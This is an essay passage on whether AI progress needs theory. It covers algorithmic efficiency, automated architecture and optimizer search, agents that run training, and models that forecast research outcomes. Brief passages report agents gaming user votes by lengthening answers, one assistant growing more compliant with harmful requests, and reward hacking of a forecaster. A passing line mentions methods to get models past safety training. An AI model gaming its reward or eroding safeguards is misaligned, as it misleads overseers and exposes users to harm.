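Deep learning may be able to go further without theory than aeronautics could. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers train AI systems directly on the measures they use to judge them, so performance can improve quickly before anyone has a mature theory. Weick, by contrast, could not make an engine cover adjust its own shape to reduce drag. Durand did build the propellers he studied, just as AI researchers build the systems they study, though the paper considers this distinctive of AI.

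### The origins of eight components

The table shows how inventors arrived at some standard components and what reasons they gave. An LSTM is a network that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read.

| Component | How it arose | Inventors' reason |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | Derived from an analysis of vanishing gradients | A memory that passes gradients on unchanged can learn over long gaps |
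| Adam (2014) | Combined two earlier optimizers | It suits noisy and sparse gradients |
| Attention (2014) | Guessed and tested, for translation | One fixed list of numbers can't hold a long sentence |
| Batch normalization (2015) | Borrowed from the practice of normalizing a network's inputs | Stable inputs spare later layers from readjusting |
| Residual connections (2015) | Guessed and tested | A layer learns a small change more easily than a whole new output |
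| Swish (2017) | Found by automated search | It scored best in tests |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Simplified an earlier layer | Rescaling matters, but subtracting the mean doesn't |
| SwiGLU (2020) | Combined a known gate with Swish | None |

Only LSTM began with a mathematical diagnosis, but the other designs were informed guesses. The inventors of attention had seen translations get worse as sentences got longer, and the inventors of residual connections had seen very deep networks fit even their training data badly. Both groups guessed at the cause and designed something to remove it.

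The table only partly supports claim (b). Later experiments contradicted the reason given for batch normalization, and SwiGLU never had one, but the inventors of the other designs gave reasons that were at least plausible. The published reasons may also make the work look more orderly than it was, since a researcher can find something that works and think of the reason afterwards.

### Which innovations saved compute

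A count of components gives SwiGLU the same importance as attention. Some researchers have instead measured how much compute better methods save. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models in 2024 and credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argued that this estimate was about ten times too high, partly because the models with newer methods also tended to use more compute. Neither the 2020 study nor the 2024 study tested by experiment where the savings came from.

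Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran the missing ablations by replacing parts of a small transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts each cut compute by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. The improvements evidently overlap, so adding one reduces the savings from another. Including other papers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture of experts brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

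The rest of the explanation depends on size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A difference in scaling exponents has this effect. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, the saving grows as

C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute that the old method uses. With invented exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the saving grows as C^0.2, so 100,000 times the compute makes it ten times as large.

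Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute of a large training run in 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total compute saved. One was an architecture built on a guess about translation, and the other came from a large sweep that corrected an earlier one. This is good evidence for the defenders of large experiments. It does not show that theory was useless, because the method measures only compute saved, and a component that prevents training from collapsing may save little compute and still be essential.

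The figure of 352 is also far from certain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. Training it with Chinchilla's ratio of text to weights takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 100,000 times as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both architectures, but they acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. The two main changes still accounted for most of the saving when Gundlach's team varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent. The total leaves out improvements in data, which Patel and Han credited with a larger gain than improvements in models in their small-scale tests.

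If savings grow with network size, small experiments could miss the best architecture for a large network because it looks unimportant, or even harmful, in a small one. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

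*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales. In the extreme version of its model, a better algorithm helps only with enough compute to exploit it, so AI systems that invented much better algorithms would still have to wait for more hardware. That is a useful warning to forecasters, but small experiments and long extrapolations do not settle whether past progress did favour large scales.

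### Ideas that became useful later

A method can also look unimportant because its main use has not yet appeared. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) compare this to "exaptation" in biology, where a trait that evolved for one function later serves another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the ear. They argue that ranking research by benchmark scores drives out such ideas before anyone finds their later use. A new approach has to compete with a baseline that has been tuned for years, and its inventors must redo much of that work to match it.

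Their examples show clearly that ideas move between fields. Few of them show that benchmarks got in the way.

Graphics processors survived because people bought them for graphics, and the ImageNet benchmark made their value for neural networks obvious. U-Net, a network for outlining cells in medical images, won a cell-tracking competition in 2015 and later became the core of many image generators. The inventors of attention supported it with scores on a standard translation test. The first paper on generative adversarial networks did not claim that its method was better than existing ones, and a reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

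The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in a 1974 thesis while working on political forecasting. This example shows the value of contact between fields, but it can't show any harm done by benchmarks, because AI's benchmark era began in 1987 by the paper's own account.

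The strongest example is the neglect of neural networks around 2000, when support vector machines, a family of convex methods, scored better on the tests of the time. LSTM gained citations slowly during those years. Lotfi and colleagues blame the benchmarks, whereas LeCun blames a preference for methods with mathematical guarantees. Both would have favored support vector machines, so we can't tell from this episode which was responsible. Neural networks may also have needed faster computers and more data before they could outperform other methods. Lotfi and colleagues give a similar explanation for neural translation, which existed by 1997 but became dominant only after computing and training methods had improved enough.

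They admit that nobody can observe an innovation that was never pursued. They compare their case to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. They also cite evidence that AI research has concentrated on fewer themes, though they accept that compute costs and industry influence contribute to this. They worry most about the future, because tests of whether a system is safe or interpretable have a much shorter record than tests of whether it can classify a photograph. If the field settles on today's safety scores, it may discard what it will later need. They propose that conferences judge papers under several separate rankings and accept the best from each. That would be worth trying even if the historical case is weak, because it would take little effort and leave benchmarks in place.

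### Failures that nobody recorded

All these histories start from things that worked. LeCun lists the telescope and the aeroplane, but not the centuries of experiments that failed to turn lead into gold. The table of eight components has the same bias, which hides the failures of theory as well as those of trial and error. People rarely write the history of a search that found nothing or a derivation that led to a design nobody used.

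The bias can hide which approach is more reliable. Suppose researchers derive 20 designs, of which 5 succeed, and guess 1,000 designs, of which 25 succeed. A historian who sees only the successes will find five times as many guesses as derivations, although a derived design was ten times as likely to work. Guessing may still have been the better use of time if each derivation took a hundred times as long. To compare the two approaches, the historian needs to know how many designs were tried and how long each one took, but for most components nobody counted the attempts.

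Measurements of progress have a related bias. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. She advised readers to treat these estimates as optimistic, because problems that progress quickly attract more attention and problems with good measures probably progress faster.

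The propeller tests are a rare exception. Durand chose all 48 combinations in advance and published the results for each, so a designer could see which ones performed badly.

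## Automated search and forecasts of results

A program that searches for designs can log every one it tries, including the failures that people rarely write up. If search alone finds designs as good as those that come from analysis, researchers may not need to understand why a design works in order to find good ones. Forecasts can test whether researchers understand their methods, because those who do should be able to predict which of two ideas will perform better before anyone runs them.

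### Architecture search

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, trained one network to design others. This network, the controller, chose the features of an architecture one at a time, such as the size and number of the filters in a layer. A program then trained the architecture on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on held-out images. Reinforcement learning used that accuracy as a reward, making the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to high accuracy. After 12,800 trial networks, the best one had a test error of 3.65 percent, about as good as the best human designs of the time. The search used 800 GPUs for roughly four weeks.

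Later methods needed less computation, and in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared two of them with random search. They drew architectures at random from the same set of candidates and stopped training the weak ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, one of the two methods, on an image benchmark and a language benchmark. They also tried random search with all the candidates sharing one set of weights, which saves most of the training. This version gave the best result any architecture search had reached on the language benchmark.

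If random choice from a set works this well, much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the set. They limited it to arrangements of operations already known to work, such as convolutions and skip connections. The search used human knowledge, though nobody had to explain why the operations worked.

### The search that found Lion

In 2023 researchers at Google searched for an optimizer in the form of a short program. They started from AdamW. The search repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed a line, and used the result to train a small network. It took about 3,000 processor days. Programs that won on small tasks often did worse on larger ones, so the researchers retested the winners on larger tasks. They also removed redundant lines by hand, which left Lion:

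u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

θ ← θ − η(u + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the gradient, m a running average of past gradients and λ the weight decay. With the usual settings, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99, so the newest gradient affects the step more than it affects the average. If m is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.3, the sum in the first line is −0.012. The new gradient therefore determines the direction of the step, even though the average stays positive at 0.0168.

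The Google team reported that Lion cut the compute for some image models by up to a factor of five. In the rerun by Wen, Hall and colleagues, Muon and the other matrix-based optimizers beat Lion on language models.

Theorists later explained part of what the search had found by proving that Lion in effect lowers the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. This constraint, which nobody had specified for the search, follows from the second line of the program. The push u is never larger than 1, so when a weight reaches 1/λ, the decay term λθ equals 1 and cancels even the largest push.

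### Language models that edit programs

Most random edits break a program. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, gets its edits from language models, which have read a great deal of working code. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of such systems, lists its uses in data centres, hardware and compiled code. DeepMind reported these gains when it introduced the system in May 2025:

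| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs in data centres | Recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | 23 percent faster on average |
| Attention code for GPUs | Up to 32.5 percent faster |
| Arithmetic circuit for an AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits |

The faster matrix code shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, which implies that this code took up about a twentieth of the training time. The gain was in a full-sized system and required no theory of neural networks. The search measured speed, which was almost exactly what Google wanted, since code that does the same calculation in less time is better regardless of why it is faster.

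For many problems, people first have to work out what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied a similar loop to training in March 2026. His autoresearch program gives an agent one file of about 630 lines, which contains a small language model and its training code. The agent edits the file, trains the model for at most five minutes, and keeps the change for later trials if the loss on held-out text falls.

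Garry's List reproduces the log of a run in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. Most of the changes were to hyperparameters, such as learning rates, warmup and the length of the attention window. Luck could account for a few of them. If 83 equivalent versions differed only by chance, the kth would have a 1/k chance of being the best so far, and about four versions after the first would set a new best, well below the agent's 15. But one of the 15 changes halved the batch size, which allows more updates within the five-minute limit. In the formula that Li and colleagues fitted, the best batch size increases with longer training, so this change may have helped only because of the time limit.

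A longer search gave better evidence. The newsletter The AI Corner reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had spent months tuning. The agent had worked on a 12-layer network. When Karpathy applied the changes to a 24-layer network, the time to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The gains therefore held at twice the depth, though the larger network was still tiny by commercial standards.

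Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's claim that a swarm of agents can improve any measure that can be evaluated with little compute, either directly or through a substitute such as training a smaller network. The condition about substitutes is hard to meet. Kaplan and colleagues also used a substitute that took little compute, and they drew the wrong conclusion from it about how large a model to build.

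### Agents that train models

Agents have also taken on whole stages of training. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave each of ten leading models six days, 1,000 GPU hours and $300 of paid model use to turn the same 30-billion-weight base model into an assistant. All ten succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra's assistant did best, closing a median of 76 percent of the gap between the base model and its official instruction-tuned version on 12 benchmarks.

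The agents then saw how users had voted on their assistants' answers and got three more days to work on the assistants. Benchmark scores rose only modestly, and the gains had no clear link to whether users preferred the new version. Some agents trained their assistants to give longer answers, and one assistant became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Without an explanation of why users voted as they did, an agent can easily improve the wrong thing.

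In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), three agent systems chose training data for three models with 3 to 7 billion weights. The largest gain in any subject was 14.8 points. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the agent kept making changes after its own working score had peaked. Two runs of the same agent shared 24 percent of the datasets that either chose, while runs of different agents shared 7 percent, so the choices evidently depended on the agent as well as on the problem. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that strong agents still struggled to manage training but did better with tools that had human knowledge of training built in.

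The largest difference in results between people and agents comes from a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The task was to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. Agents based on Claude, Anthropic's model, closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had found what worked in the small setting, and their score did not show which parts of the method depended on that setting.

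*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested whether an agent searches better when it works more like a scientist. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a number, write the code, run the test and compare the result with its prediction. Its task was to find short recurring patterns in DNA, and it wrote a program that beat a standard tool. Smith then removed parts of the procedure one by one in a preregistered test. Seven of the ten versions did no better than drawing separate attempts from the same model and keeping the best. The full procedure did worse than this baseline and used seven to eight times as much text. The best version was given only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt.

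Smith concludes that automated research amounts to sampling, selecting and remixing what the model learned in training. One task with tests that need few resources is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. His result does show that an agent's stated hypotheses can be unrelated to its success, so researchers should not accept them as explanations without a separate experiment. "Search without theory" is also a slightly misleading name for this work, because the model had learned from human writing, which includes theories.

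### Research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the usual way AI improves as "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Critics describe the field in much the same way, but Anthropic concludes that AI can automate most of this work. One piece of evidence is a test in which Anthropic gives each new model some code for training a small network and asks for a faster version that passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

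The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

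The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still finds the conclusion unsurprising because it agrees with what people inside the companies had been saying.

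Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies. Progress comes from training compute as well as from better methods, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. In the simplest model, where the two matter equally,

speed of progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

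With the same compute, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Her final estimate is about ten times the labour, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

A company can therefore speed up research a great deal by automating trial and error. However, the assessment measures how fast scores rise, and a laboratory could reach the same scores whether or not it knows why its methods work. Knowing why could help it choose better experiments, which matters more when labour is plentiful and compute for experiments is the scarce input. According to the formula, a laboratory that got twice as much from the same experiments by choosing them better would progress about 1.4 times as fast.

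### Which of two ideas will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether anyone can make such choices. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get a language model past its safety training. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them. The forecaster read descriptions of the two ideas, without results, and predicted the winner.

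For 45 pairs about language models, the researchers recruited 25 specialists, five for each topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 22 | 48.9 |
| Best specialist on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0 |
| Language model trained on past results | 29 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would get about 22 or 23 right. Individual specialists' answers matched the majority 75 percent of the time, but their shared opinions did not help them predict the results. They often chose the idea with more complicated mathematics when the simpler one had won, which suggests that what Lipton and Steinhardt called mathiness sways experts.

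This is some of the most direct evidence that specialists don't understand why their methods succeed. It is weaker than it looks, because the pairs exclude the many ideas any specialist would reject at once, and people choosing their own experiments know far more than a summary contains. Specialists also do well at narrower forecasts. Yang and colleagues predicted which learning rate would suit a wider network, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. Those forecasts extended a known recipe to a new size, whereas here the forecaster had to compare two different recipes.

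The winning system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Wen, Si and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a program that looks up older papers. It was right on 77 percent of the full set of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent. That may have been better than chance, although the researchers say it was not. They asked each question twice with the ideas in opposite orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25 percent.

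They also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Its accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer, and it still did well when they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. A harder problem is that authors may tune their own method more than the baseline. A system trained on their results would then learn to predict which idea wins in published comparisons, which could differ from the idea that would win if both were tuned equally.

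A small test used only unpublished results. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out new ideas, and the system picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons of these ideas with a baseline. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan also trained models on published comparisons, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). Their small models matched or beat much larger models without this training, but the study did not test whether the forecasts help anyone choose projects.

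### Forecasts from past experiments

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 2,653 experiments of their own for *Language Models as AI Research World Models* instead of using published comparisons. The experiments covered nine settings, including training several small language models and tuning software that runs a finished model. They took 171,862 processor hours, more than half as many as SmolLM3's main training run.

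Claude Opus 5 read a description of each setting and a proposed change, then predicted how much the change would improve the score. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of changes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. "Similar cases" is a simple statistical method that averages the results of the most similar past changes.

| Setting | Opus 5, no past results | Similar cases | Opus 5 with past results |
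|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Teaching mathematics from a stronger model's answers | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Past results improved the forecasts far more than extra reasoning did. On the small language model, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. With past results, the weakest of 13 models ranked the changes better than the strongest did without them.

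Results from other settings also improved the forecasts. For each of five small language models with different recipes, adding records from the other four raised the correlation, from 0.63 to 0.73 on average. When Opus 5 picked three of sixteen candidate changes, the loss from missing the best one fell by about half, although one of the five recipes showed no gain. All five models had fewer than 200 million weights, so nobody knows whether records from small models would help with very large ones.

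The simple method failed, for example, on a recipe called Nanochat. It predicted that a certain kind of change to Muon would improve the model by 0.018, because that kind of change had helped in most settings. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035, without seeing any past results.

### Correct forecasts without reasons

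The Nanochat forecast took a changed condition into account, as we would expect from someone who understood the recipe. A forecaster that kept correctly predicting the effects of such changes would have to contain the relevant information in some form, but nobody else could read it.

A forecaster trained on thousands of experiments with ordinary networks might correctly choose s = 0.25 for the hypothetical dampers, which scale down each layer's output, in a 16-layer network. If it is also right about a network whose layers all add nearly the same thing, it may have learned something equivalent to the explanation. If it is wrong, its users had no way to foresee the failure, whereas someone who knows why 0.25 works in ordinary networks can tell which assumption the new one breaks.

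Training a model to reason before it makes a forecast doesn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate. Wen, Si and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using arguments it had written for answers that proved correct. It was 48 percent accurate, compared with 77 percent when trained on the outcomes alone. They suspect that the arguments were poor because the model had been close to guessing when it wrote them. People can also be right for the wrong reason, as Ioffe and Szegedy were about batch normalization.

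A correct forecast without a reason is useful knowledge, but it is not an explanation in the sense used here, because it gives no account that anyone could check or apply to a new case. The forecast may also stop being correct once people rely on it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses predicted gains as the reward for training a model to propose experiments. The paper notes that such training can favour proposals whose gains the forecaster overestimates, which raises the reward without improving anything.

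### Whether cheap trials make analysis unnecessary

At five minutes each, 700 experiments take less than two and a half days. If an agent can find a warmup length for a small network over a weekend, nobody needs to derive it. To that extent, short trials weaken claim (c). The case for analysis is strongest where trials remain expensive. Adding agents doesn't make repeated full training runs affordable, so a company still has to know which results from small networks will carry over to large ones.

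Automated search could also supply the data that explanations need. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that failed to improve anything, because these records helped with later forecasts. At least the companies that run the agents would then have data on the kind of failures missing from the field's history.

The usual log is poor evidence of why a change works, though. An agent that keeps every improvement tests its fortieth change on top of the earlier ones it kept, so the log does not show what that change would do alone. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements overlap, so the order in which they are tested matters. Durand's propeller tests were more informative because they varied every property against every other. An agent could run that kind of experiment just as easily, with several seeds and a control for each suspected cause. But it would need instructions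 to look for causes, because a reward for lowering the loss does not encourage this.
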